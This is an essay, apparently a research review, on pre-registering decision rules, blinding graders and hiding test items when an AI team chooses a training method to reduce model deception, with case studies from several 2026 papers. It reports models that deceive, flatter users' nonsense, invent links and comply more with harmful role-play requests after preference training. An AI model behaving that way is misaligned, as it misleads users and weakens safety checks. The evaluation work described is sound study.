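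An alignment team could borrow the rest of the design by letting developers work with one set of deception scenarios and keeping back variants with a different employer, language or temptation. A method that improved on the public scenarios but not on the variants would no longer pass. This would catch a method that had learned the details of the public scenarios, but not one that worked only for that general kind of scenario. AlgoPerf's variants have the same limit, since each is a small change to a task that contestants already know.

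Another way to restrict tuning is to require the same settings for every task. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 entries that each had to use the same configuration, apart from batch size, on all nine tasks. The top-ranked entry reached the target on only six. The ranking also depended on how strict the targets were, with Muon rising from sixth place to first when every target was made 12% easier. Limiting tuning makes a comparison fairer, but somebody still has to justify the targets.

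### Private test sets

A private test set, or private holdout, hides all its items so developers can't train on them. But it may measure something slightly different from the public test, in which case secrecy can make its scores more misleading.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI companies, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. Each company's model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus noise. Customers' satisfaction depends on the same abilities, weighted by what they need. The paper measures the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matches best.

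When all the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs in which language models made the companies' decisions.

The cause was a difference in weights between the private and public versions. Take a clinical test that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and a model that scores 60 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning. Its result is

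0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 80 = 67

If the private version is 45% knowledge and 55% reasoning, the same model gets

0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 80 = 71

The score rises by four points, but the model is no more useful to a doctor. (These numbers are illustrative, except the 65%, which is the simulation's weight on knowledge.) When the researchers kept the weights the same and made only the reporting private, the pattern disappeared.

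The simulation is weaker evidence about whether secrecy changes what developers build. In runs where the companies followed fixed rules, 93 to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities differently. The researchers also chose the benchmarks' weights by hand. Four of the 13 results reversed when they considered only the customers who cared most about safety. Dave and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards.

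Even so, the risk is easy to guard against. The deception team could write one pool of scenarios, sort them by type, and split each type between the public and private sets in the same proportion. It should put close variants of a scenario in the same set, since a developer who has seen one would know most of what is in the other. Running the baseline on both sets would then show whether they are about equally hard.

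Readers also need to know how a private test worked. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record to accompany published test results, based on a review of 52 papers. Evaluators filling in its checklist would state how they kept graders from knowing the condition or the model's identity, and how they assessed the quality of that blinding. They would also state how they separated the items used for piloting, tuning and final testing, what rules govern changes after the split, and how they protect, refresh and control access to held-out items over time.

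The question about the quality of blinding is particularly useful, because anyone can remove a label and call the graders blind. But the checklist doesn't define a good answer, and judging by current reports, many evaluators will probably leave the question blank. Reuel and colleagues applied part of their framework to 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

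### A blinded protocol for one alignment method

The deception team could combine these designs as follows. The protocol is a synthesis of them, and not a tested standard.

1. The developers freeze the new method, the baseline and the decision rule, and register all three. An automated job trains 20 models with each method, along with the control models fine-tuned on unrelated examples.
2. A key holder from outside the team gives each checkpoint, or saved model, a random code and removes names, dates and logs that could identify it. The key holder then publishes a hash of the list that matches codes to methods.
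3. A test holder, who has kept the final items from the developers, runs every checkpoint in random order with the same software and settings. The test holder repeats crashed runs only under a rule fixed in advance.
4. Graders receive the answers from all the checkpoints shuffled together, without codes.
5. Auditors spend equal time on four models from each method and one known deceiver, in random order, and rank them by how much they deceive.
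6. The analyst completes the program on shuffled labels and registers it.
7. The graders guess which method produced a sample of the answers, and the key holder checks their guesses.
8. The key holder releases the list once, to everyone, and the program applies the decision rule.

The team should label later analyses as exploratory and not use them to change the verdict. It should also decide in advance how it will use the auditors' ranking. For instance, a known deceiver near the top could be a reason to void the audit, and a poor ranking of the new models could be a reason to retest.

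The hash stops the key holder from changing the list unnoticed after seeing the results. The list needs a long random string added before hashing, because otherwise somebody could discover the list by hashing every possible one until a hash matched. With 20 models of each kind, leaving out the controls, there are about 138 billion possible lists, which a fast computer can search.

The team's kill criterion requires someone to check capability after the first three seeds. The key holder can do this check and tell the others only whether to continue. In a small team, one person could hold both the key and the test, as long as the tests run automatically. That person shouldn't grade answers or write the analysis.

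When graders are asked to guess which method produced each answer, they may identify the new method by noticing that it works. To prevent this, the key holder can have them guess on 400 answers they have already marked as honest, half from each method. Graders who can't tell the methods apart will get about 200 right, and have only about a 3% chance of getting 220 or more right. They should guess after they finish grading, so that they don't look for clues while they grade.

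If the graders get 220 or more right, the blinding has probably failed, but the result isn't necessarily wrong. A recognisable style does little harm when graders are checking whether a model's statement contradicts a fact it was given, because they have little discretion. It matters much more for borderline answers. The team could have another model rewrite those answers in a common style, check a sample to make sure their meaning was preserved, and have new graders judge them again. If the new method passes only with the original grades, the team should keep the baseline and retest.

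## What happened in AI studies that registered their criteria?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) combined registration, blinded grading and equivalence limits in one large experiment. The experiment compared ways of running a model rather than training one, but a team choosing a training method has to make the same measurement decisions.

### Does scaffolding make models less safe?

Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools or divide up a task. Companies usually publish safety scores for models answering questions without scaffolding. Gringras asked whether those scores still hold when scaffolding is added.

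The experiment used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and 2,617 items from four safety benchmarks. These cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- With ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
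- With the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- With map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and scoring rules on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry. A scaffold would count as equivalent to direct answers if the data showed that its effect lay within two percentage points either way. The plan also listed 29 analysis choices that researchers could reasonably make differently.

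The grading was single-blind. A program first removed traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model. This mattered for the 19% of answers that another language model judged. For the rest, a program compared multiple-choice answers with the key.

After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained:

| How the model ran | Safe answers | Difference from direct answers, in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
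|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | Equivalent |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | Equivalent |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | Clear loss |

The small safety losses with ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were statistically significant, but they were also within the equivalence margin. A team whose rule was to reject any significant loss of safety would have rejected both scaffolds over losses of less than one point.

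But the equivalence result holds only for the average across models. With the multi-agent scaffold, Llama 4 gained 3.8 points while GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each lost 3.9. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the pooled change was 0.4. A team should apply its margin to the model it intends to use, because the average over several models can stay within the margin even when that model's score falls sharply.

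### When the measurement causes the effect

Much of the map-reduce loss seems to have come from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when a model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras restored the options and tested five models on 200 questions each. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The change also altered the instructions for each part, so restoring the options may not explain the whole recovery.

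In another experiment, measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points between the same questions asked with and without answer options. A language model graded the open-ended answers, so some of this gap may come from differences between the graders.

The choice of grader alone could create an effect. For the refusal benchmark, the registration specified a language model as judge, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Gringras later returned to the registered judge and compared five exploratory findings under both methods, and only one stayed about the same. An apparent fall of 14.2 points in one measure of DeepSeek V3.2's behaviour became a rise of 3.6, and the apparent rate of information leaks dropped from 39.3% of cases to 4.4%.

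Registration didn't prevent the switch to the keyword program, but it gave readers a dated statement of which grader should count, so Gringras could not just keep whichever one gave the more interesting result. The registered judge is also open to doubt. It agreed with a second language model on about 95% of the answers checked, but a smaller check with a third model found only moderate agreement on this benchmark (a kappa of 0.49).

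The registration also used the wrong items to measure sycophancy, which no statistical rule could fix. The items tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention. Gringras added a sycophancy benchmark in an addendum and kept the original items as a control. If the study had been a registered report, peer reviewers might have caught the mistake before any data were collected.

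### Specification curves

A specification curve shows a study's results under many reasonable combinations of analytic choices, usually sorted by effect size. It is closely related to the multiverse analysis that Bell and Kampman recommend.

The main curve in *Safety Under Scaffolding* varied three choices:

- all four benchmarks, or leaving out sycophancy or the refusal benchmark
- all six models, or leaving out Opus 4.6 or DeepSeek V3.2
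- counting unreadable answers as unsafe, or leaving them out

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 analyses. Map-reduce significantly reduced safety in all of them, with the odds of a safe answer 0.51 to 0.73 times the odds with direct answers. The results for the other scaffolds were less stable. The multi-agent scaffold had a significant effect in 15 of the 18 analyses, and ReAct had one in 12.

A larger, exploratory curve varied nine choices and produced 384 analyses. Of the 256 that included map-reduce, 233 found a significant loss. For the multi-agent scaffold, the main analysis had found a small loss in safety, but 74.2% of the exploratory analyses found a significant improvement. A researcher who was free to pick an analysis after seeing the results could have reported either that this scaffold improves safety or that it reduces it.

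Researchers still have to choose which analyses to include in the curve. If each of the 29 registered choices had only two options, they would produce more than 500 million combinations. The registered plan was to run 1,000 to 2,000 analyses, considerably more than Gringras ran.

Agreement across a curve is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every analysis uses the same data. All 18 main analyses found a loss with map-reduce, but all 18 used answers from runs in which the model had dropped the answer options. Analysing the data in different ways can't reveal a flaw in the experiment itself. A team choosing a method should register one analysis to make the decision and use the curve to check how much the verdict depends on that analysis.

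### Three studies that missed their thresholds

*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) comes closest to a choice between methods. An AI research agent directed by Lu tested ideas from solid-state physics for making language models smaller. Lu dropped one of five ideas before any experiment because other researchers had already published equivalent methods. The other four reached small pilot experiments. To pass, an effect had to exceed the baseline noise by at least three standard deviations across at least three seeds. Lu registered separate conditions for shelving an idea.

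In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a small model trained on problems about cause and effect. Earlier work had found that the model's internal activity contained the right causal structure even when its answers followed a misleading correlation. Xun tested whether an intervention could make the model use that structure.

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) examined whether a steering dose chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent.

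| Test | Registered criterion | Observed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transform the weights so that more can be removed (Lu) | Shelve if under 30% can go at a 2% cost in perplexity | 5.4% | Shelved |
| Let the model attend only to nearby text (Lu) | Shelve if perplexity rises by 5% or more | 96% rise | Shelved |
| Predict how far each layer can shrink (Lu) | Shelve if the correlation is below 0.30 | −0.43 | Claim shelved |
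| Store common words more compactly (Lu) | Correlation of at least 0.65 between a word's rarity and the space it needs | 0.016 | Shelved |
| Link the internal signal to answers (Xun) | Measurable in at least 25 of 50 problems | 11 | Followed the registered failure branch |
| Match the signal across kinds of evidence (Xun) | Similarity of at least 0.7 | 0.06 to 0.07 | Gave up transferring a readout between them |
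| Use the signal on new kinds of problem (Xun) | Accuracy score above a set floor | 0.366 at worst (chance is 0.5) | Turned from reading the signal to intervening |
| Correct the answers when a detector calls for it (Xun) | Remaining bias of at most 0.08 | 0.382 | Registered a test without the detector |
| Correct the answers every time (Xun) | Remaining bias of at most 0.08 | 0.264 | Did not run the planned follow-up |
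| Forecast the dose shift for Gemma-3-12B (Pinto) | A higher dose needed as an agent, with the largest relative shift of six | A lower dose, 62% of the chat dose | Reported the forecast as refuted |
| Test whether editing an agent's instructions moves the dose (Pinto) | A free preliminary check must find cases it can rank | None, in all six combinations tried | Refused to launch |

(Perplexity is another way to express loss, and a higher value means worse predictions.)

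Most of these results missed by so much that the exact threshold hardly mattered. The 96% rise in perplexity would have exceeded a limit of 50% as well as one of 5%. In these cases, the registered criteria were useful because they made the researchers stop, or change direction in a way they had already chosen.

### What the failures reveal about the rules

The test of a method that attends only to nearby text shows why a pass condition needs a good baseline. The method had to beat its registered baseline by three standard deviations, and it did so by almost 9,000. But that baseline, a cruder limit on attention, had a perplexity of about 12,900, compared with 46 for the method and 24 for the unmodified model. Lu shelved the method because it failed a separate condition that compared it with the unmodified model. Under the pass condition alone, the method would have gone on to a full-scale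 experiment despite nearly doubling the perplexity.

One of Lu's checks passed, but the data later turned out to be faulty. Lu had required a correlation of at least 0.40 between measurements from two of the pilots, and found 0.523. But on average, 84% of the positions in one set of measurements were filler that pads short texts to a standard length. Without the filler, the correlation was 0.047. Setting the criterion in advance and applying it correctly did not prevent the error, so a team should examine its measurements as closely after a pass as after a failure.

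A simple verdict would have hidden how Xun's detector failed. It seemed suitably cautious in calibration. In the final test, it never triggered in the 2,400 cases that needed a correction, but it triggered in about 7% of the cases that didn't, above the limit of 2%. The method still met two of the five registered criteria. One required it to preserve a certain relationship in the answers, which it did because it had changed nothing. Xun first logged that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping, then corrected the entry after checking the individual records. A rule that limits harm should also require evidence that the method ran.

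Xun also wrote the conclusion for each possible outcome in advance. This prevents a researcher from softening a failure, but the conclusion can still claim too much. The conclusion that applied here was that a whole family of linear interventions cannot work. The evidence was two strengths of intervention in one small model, and the remaining bias was still falling at the higher strength (0.382, 0.311, 0.264). Xun is more careful in the list of limitations.

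The registered verdict in Pinto's study was to stop, even though the results looked excellent. On four models, Pinto's predictor of the dose shift explained 99.9% of the variance, compared with 91% for a published rival. But the uncertainty ranges of their errors overlapped, and four models were too few to tell the predictors apart. The failed forecast for Gemma-3-12B showed that stopping was justified.

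Refusing to launch the experiment cost nothing and avoided spending money on a run that could not have given a usable answer. Pinto acknowledges that the decision also left the study without a test of whether changing an agent's instructions causes the dose to shift.

Pinto did not follow every registered rule so closely. Among the models with valid results, only Llama-3.1-8B needed a higher dose as an agent. In the main analysis, the shift was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.27. That analysis included doses above a validity limit, which two of the registrations had required leaving out. Without those doses, the interval runs from −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. Pinto reports both results, but the one that follows the registered rule deserves more weight.

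Pinto also searched the project's code for every outcome named in 299 registered decision rules. Nobody had written the scoring code for two rules in a completed study. Pinto wrote it after seeing the data, so the scoring was no longer blind, and both predictions passed. A team can avoid this problem by running its scoring program before registration on invented data, with one example for each possible verdict.

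### Why "unscoreable" needs its own category

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) lists the outcome of each of its 42 registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. Li and Sreedhar studied small language models that learn a rule early in pretraining and then lose it, even though the training text still contains examples of the rule. One model learned to follow a girl's name with "she" and later went back to "he", the more common pronoun.

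A prediction was unscoreable if its test broke down, which could happen because a measuring instrument failed its own check or because an edit to the training text damaged abilities it should have left alone. In one experiment, Li and Sreedhar replaced a share of the pronouns that supported the rule and predicted that the models would lose it. All three models did, but in two of them the edit also damaged unrelated abilities, so the result could not show that the missing support was responsible. Li and Sreedhar therefore threw out the result, although it would have counted in their favour.

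An unscoreable result counts neither for nor against the prediction, like a void result under the deception team's rule. Of the 34 scored predictions, 65% passed. The pass rate would be 71% if all eight unscoreable predictions counted as passes, and 52% if they counted as failures. If the paper left them out, it would still report 65%, but readers would not know that almost a fifth of the tests could not be scored.

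Running more random seeds may settle an inconclusive result, but an unscoreable result requires repairing the test. Researchers could abuse the unscoreable category by finding a fault in every test that went badly. Li and Sreedhar limited this risk by setting the validity checks beforehand, and they also describe how the discarded result would have counted.

The list weights all predictions equally, although some matter much more than others. One prediction failed by only 0.008. Another group of failures became a main finding of the paper, because adding examples of the rule did not restore the rule, even at three times the density at which models normally retain it.

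### How can readers check that the criteria came first?

The studies offer different kinds of proof:

| Record | Used by | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with an outside registry | Gringras | What the plan said, and when the registry received it | Whether the researcher had already seen results |
| Dated commit | Lu; Li and Sreedhar | The order of changes in the saved history | The true date, unless an outsider had a copy at the time |
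| File hash in the author's own log | Xun | That a released file matches the one hashed | When the author computed the hash |

A commit is a saved version of a project in Git, the software most programmers use to track changes. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents, its date and the commit before it, so changing an old commit changes every later identifier. But the date comes from the researcher's own computer, and the researcher can set that to any date or rebuild the whole history before publishing it. Lu calls the timestamp immutable, which is too strong. It is good evidence only if an outsider, such as a hosting service, recorded the commit when it was new. The same is true of the tag Li and Sreedhar used to mark their frozen plan and the register of 47 designs Pinto released with the project's code.

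The hashes in Xun's own log have no independently recorded date. Posting each hash on a public site that records dates would have supplied one, much as the postmark was meant to in 1966. Xun also used MD5, an old hash function for which people can construct two different files with the same hash, a separate weakness that a newer function would fix.

Automatic enforcement needs checking too. Lu had a program meant to block publication if no earlier registration existed. In September 2026, Lu found that none of the project's settings files switched it on and no evidence that any ever had.

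Even an outside registry can't show that a researcher wrote the plan before running the experiment. A badly failed prediction is some evidence of this, since nobody who had already seen that only 5.4% of weights could be removed would have registered a forecast of 55 to 75%. A passed criterion provides no such evidence, so developers who want their own method adopted need independent proof of the plan's date more than researchers who report a failure do.

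None of these records shows experiments that the researcher never registered, such as nineteen methods that failed in private before the twentieth worked. A complete public list of experiments helps. Lu's catalogue contains 18 concluded studies, 17 of them negative, but Lu maintains it, and readers couldn't tell from it whether an experiment had been left out. An outsider could check such a list against the computing provider's record of every job the team ran.

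These five studies are a selected sample. All are 2026 papers, mostly preprints, four by a single author and the other by two. Researchers who publish their failed criteria in this much detail are probably unusually committed to registration, and others may have abandoned a failed project without publishing anything. Lu's 17 negative results out of 18 are therefore weak evidence of how often registered methods fail in general. No study here compared teams that registered rules with similar teams that didn't, so it is unknown how many of these failures the researchers would have reported without registering rules.

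## What does registering criteria cost, and what does it leave unsolved?

Registering a decision rule takes time and limits what a team can do later. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman et al.) reports on six doctoral students who were observed using a short registration form, which gives early evidence of how machine learning researchers react to those limits.

### Six students and a two-part form

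The form has two parts because people who build predictive models usually can't say beforehand which model will work. Before training anything, researchers fill in part A, which covers the research question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the data, the performance measure and the baselines. They can then train and compare models freely. Before they open the test data, they fill in part B, where they describe the final model, state whether they have already seen the test data and report any changes to part A.

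The choice of outcome and measure can determine the conclusion. In an earlier project, Hofman and others predicted how often people would share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten shares was right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation in that number.

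In 90-minute sessions, the students predicted depression from American teenagers' survey answers. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to an approach before training. Without the form, those students would probably have framed the problem in two ways and kept whichever scored better.

Five of the six saw benefits, and four said the form would reduce machine learning's version of p-hacking. All six also saw obstacles, including the time it takes, less room for creativity and the difficulty of choosing a measure in advance. During training, one student came to think another way of filling in missing answers was better, but kept to the registered one.

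*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes how students used a registration form designed to prevent unreliable test scores. When asked afterwards what they would do about a disappointing score, three students described steps such as retuning the model and testing it again, which would make the final score unreliable unless they reported it. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, concludes in the paper that registration is still an honour system and warns against treating it as a stamp of good science.

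Six students at one university, working quickly on a task someone else chose, can show how people misunderstand a form, but not how often registration improves a decision. Other evidence about the drawbacks of registration comes from outside machine learning. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites 2022 work by Sarafoglou and colleagues in which researchers reported that registration could increase stress and lengthen projects, but recommended it overall.

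### Work that nobody can plan

Much method development is exploratory. *Embracing Transparency* (2024) reports interviews with early-career researchers in human-computer interaction, several of whom thought registration made sense only for a study with a hypothesis. One believed that researchers can't change their method after registering, a common misunderstanding.

The usual reply is to explore freely and register only the confirming test. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends this for studies that treat AI agents like participants in a psychology experiment. She would let researchers report unexpected findings if they label them as exploratory. The deception team could try forty versions of its method, then register one comparison with new seeds and hidden test items, so the earlier exploration can't bias the result.

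This reply is weaker when researchers also explore different tests. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number seen earlier. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. A researcher could find a favourable version, register it and honestly confirm it with new runs. The result would be true of that version but misleading about anchoring in general.

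Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering, but they could still lie or forget. For a choice between training methods, it is safer to have someone other than the developers choose the deciding test before exploration starts. If several tests seem equally reasonable, the team can register all of them, along with a rule for combining the results.

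### The cost in time

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration is useful for an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. She replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because researchers can easily run variants until one gives the result they want. Registration discourages this, as higher costs used to. But when a test is that quick and cheap, repeating it on fresh data may be more useful than writing a long plan.

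Plans can be short. The form used by Hofman and colleagues has 14 questions, and Lu commits a plain-text file with one main measure before each pilot. Most of the resources needed for the deception team's rule go to its 40 training runs and 20,000 capability items. Skipping these would save time, but because scores are noisy, the team would be less sure which method is better.

A plan can also specify in advance how it will change. Vaccaro gives the example of a pilot in which the questions may be too hard or too easy for the agents. If accuracy is below 20%, the researchers add 500 tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they switch to harder questions from a reserve set. Because the plan already covers both cases, they don't have to stop and write a new one.

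Some researchers think publishing code is enough, since anyone can rerun a computational experiment. Vaccaro points out that the code for the final experiment doesn't show which variants a team abandoned, and that reviewers rarely have the time or money to look for them.

Vaccaro acknowledges that researchers sometimes have to report an analysis they no longer think is best, like the student with the missing answers. Short plans and amendments don't eliminate this problem. Reporting the registered analysis is reasonable when the alternative would be only slightly better, but if the registered test turns out to be broken, the team should declare the result void.

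### Plans that researchers break

In 2014, the journal *Psychological Science* became the first to award badges for open research practices, including one for pre-registration. It had awarded 296 pre-registration badges by the end of 2022, and dropped the badges about a decade after introducing them. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* explains that researchers often departed from their plans and reported this poorly or not at all. An article could also earn the badge no matter how vague its plan was.

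There is strong evidence that researchers depart from their registered plans. Researchers in Belgium checked 23 papers from the journal against their registrations. All but two had departed from the plan, and only one disclosed every departure. Some departures were only inconsistent terms, but others were changes to the statistical analysis after the fact. A Dutch team examined 459 registered studies and found that more than half had added or omitted hypotheses.

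Departures from registered plans are common beyond psychology. About three quarters of registered studies across five fields had at least one, according to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024). The paper argues that if researchers feel free to adjust a plan, it doesn't control the rate of false positives, even in a study that follows it.

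This is a serious objection to loose amendment rules, but it applies mainly to changes that depend on the results. If the deception team could choose between two analyses after seeing its data, and each had a 2.5% chance of passing a useless method, the chance that at least one would pass it could be as high as 5%. A change made before the affected results exist gives the method no extra chance to pass.

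Even plans that researchers often break may do some good. Vaccaro cites several comparisons in which registered studies reported smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Registration may have reduced bias, which would explain the difference, but more careful researchers may also be more likely to register.

*Psychological Science* still encourages registration. Authors must now state what they registered and whether they departed from it, and the journal encourages them to list each departure in a table with the original plan, the reason, the timing and its effect on the interpretation of the results. Reviewers also look for flexible choices in unregistered studies because, as the editor Simine Vazire points out, checking only registered ones would give researchers an incentive not to register.

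Someone has to check whether a study followed its registered plan. In a survey of 34 psychology editors, respondents said they personally did this about 65% of the time, and 35% had no formal way to check. *RegCheck* (2026) describes a tool for comparing registrations with the resulting papers, which could reduce the work.

Some AI researchers already report departures from their registered plans. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, lists its departures in a separate section. The paper states that the registration came before the preprint went online, but readers also need to know whether it came before the data.

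A company's internal rule may have no outside readers. The deception team can make departures from the registered rule harder to miss by having a program apply it and sending the program's result to the same people who receive the developers' recommendation.

### How much of the case against registered reports applies?

Gundersen, in a column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asks why AI researchers have ignored registered reports. He found that none of the twenty top-ranked AI journals accepted them. The column seems to predate the NeurIPS pilot of 2020, so that survey is old, but his account of their drawbacks is still useful:

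- They don't suit theoretical work.
- They don't suit exploratory experiments, which have no hypothesis to test.
- Waiting for reviewers is risky when another group may publish the idea first.
- Most conferences have one deadline and one round of review, and a registered report needs two.
- AI conferences exist largely to spread results quickly, so registered reports may fit better in journals.

The last three drawbacks come from peer review and hardly apply to a team that only dates and stores its own rule. As Hofman and colleagues note, registration needs only a third party willing to record the date, whereas a registered report needs qualified reviewers. The limit on theoretical work matters little here because choosing a training method is an empirical question. The limit on exploratory work does apply, but a team can address it by registering only its final comparison.

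Gundersen concludes that he can't build a case against registered reports. He cites his own finding that 81% of the research at top AI conferences was experimental, so most of the field could in principle use them for at least some of its work.

Registration alone loses two benefits of the longer process. Nobody reviews the plan before the experiment, when a reviewer could still catch a mistake like the wrong sycophancy items in Gringras's study, and nobody promises to publish a negative result. A company can recover part of the first benefit by having a colleague from another team spend an afternoon looking for faults in the plan, and part of the second by keeping a list of rejected methods that every team can search.

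### Harms nobody thought to measure

A fixed set of tests can't detect a harm that none of them covers. Lu had a small version of this problem when checking whether new ideas had already been published. The check compared each idea with a catalogue of papers, so it missed a relevant paper that nobody had added. Lu later found it in a footnote.

The Olmo models, which the research institute Ai2 develops in the open, provide a more important example. One stage of their training uses Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity, examined what Dolci would teach a model before they trained on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes their method.

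For *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire researchers ran preferred and rejected answers through a model and identified the concepts active inside it. They then tested which concepts appeared significantly more often with the preferred answers, since training should strengthen those. The paper reports that the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what models went on to learn. Most of the case studies used Llama models trained on Dolci, so they provide more evidence about the data than about Olmo.

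The training improved general performance but also made models more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction. One prompt asked for help with a thriller in which a character illegally converts a handgun to fully automatic fire. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found a similar change in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose compliance with harmful role-play requests rose from 39.3% to 70.0% after preference training.

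Ai2 (2026) describes this as a regression that researchers knew to test for, and a registered limit on harmful compliance would probably have caught it. But that limit would have missed a change no one had thought to test for, the models' new preference for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

An existing sycophancy test showed almost no change, because the models had become more flattering only when users sent them profound-sounding nonsense about physics. A non-inferiority test on average sycophancy would have passed the method. The models also gave many more links in reply to sensitive questions. Almost all the addresses were invented, though the links looked helpful until people checked them.

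The natural reply is to combine fixed criteria with an open-ended search. But a search produces false alarms. If a team compares 100 behaviours at the 5% level, a harmless method will look worse on about five of them. If it searches only the new method's model, it will also blame the method for problems the baseline shares. The team should therefore search both models equally and decide beforehand what a discovery will do to the decision. For example:

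| Discovery | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A behaviour looks worse in the search | Test both methods on new prompts before counting it |
| Confirmed, and on a list of severe harms written beforehand, such as help with weapons | Don't adopt the method, whatever its other scores |
| Confirmed and clearly minor, such as the fish stories | Adopt if the method passes everything else, and add a test to the next rule |
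| Confirmed, but people disagree about how serious it is | A named colleague who hasn't seen the method's other scores decides |

The team may want to repair the method instead of dropping it. One of the repairs that Bhalla and colleagues tested changes the reward, the number that training tries to increase:

new reward = old reward − λ × s

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted trait, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A repaired method counts as a new method, so it has to pass the deciding test again with new seeds.

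The evidence for finding these problems is stronger than the evidence for repairing them. In one check, Goodfire's researchers planted mentions of goblins in some of the training answers, which made a model mention goblins in about half its responses. Their method found the cause and removed the effect. This shows that the method can find a strong planted effect, but not how many natural ones it misses. Goodfire, which sells software based on this work, says its repairs restored refusals of harmful requests but only partly fixed the invented links and the physics flattery.

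Other researchers had less success with a different kind of training data. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports attempts to change broad behaviours by removing suspect examples from fine-tuning data, including with variants of Goodfire's approach. These attempts often did worse than random baselines, so a team shouldn't adopt a method on the assumption that it can filter out any harm it finds later.

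### Public thresholds and hidden items

If a team publishes its rule, developers will aim for the threshold. This can be harmless, since the team wants deception to fall by four points. A limit on harm is more of a problem because developers may treat it as an allowance. If ten successive methods each lower capability by 0.9 points, each passes a one-point margin against the current baseline, but together they lower it by nine points. The team can prevent this by also comparing every new method with a fixed older model and limiting the total loss.

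Published test items may also enter training data. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) report in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* that later training can revive the effect of test items a model saw during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning mostly brought back memorised answers, while reinforcement learning produced broader gains from the leaked items. Two methods that start from the same pretrained model may therefore benefit unequally from the same leak, and the team could mistake that difference for evidence that one method is better.

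A team can avoid most of this by publishing the rule and withholding the items, as machine learning competitions have long withheld their test answers. Registries such as OSF also let researchers date a plan now and release it later, which helps with a worry one student in the Hofman study had, that other researchers would copy registered ideas. The deception team could publish its threshold, the number of items and the kinds of scenario, along with a hash of the items. It could then release the items after the decision and write new ones for the next method.

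Keeping the items secret makes their faults harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect them before they affect a decision. The team could have an outside reviewer check the items in confidence, but each person who sees them adds to the risk of a leak.

### When a company changes its own rule

Registration can show that a company broke or changed its rule, but it can't make the company follow it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is comparable, although it governs the development of potentially dangerous models, not the choice of training methods. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

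On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member described the new approach as more flexible than being bound in advance. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary and says the revision keeps what worked, improves what didn't, and makes its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes public risk reports, external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

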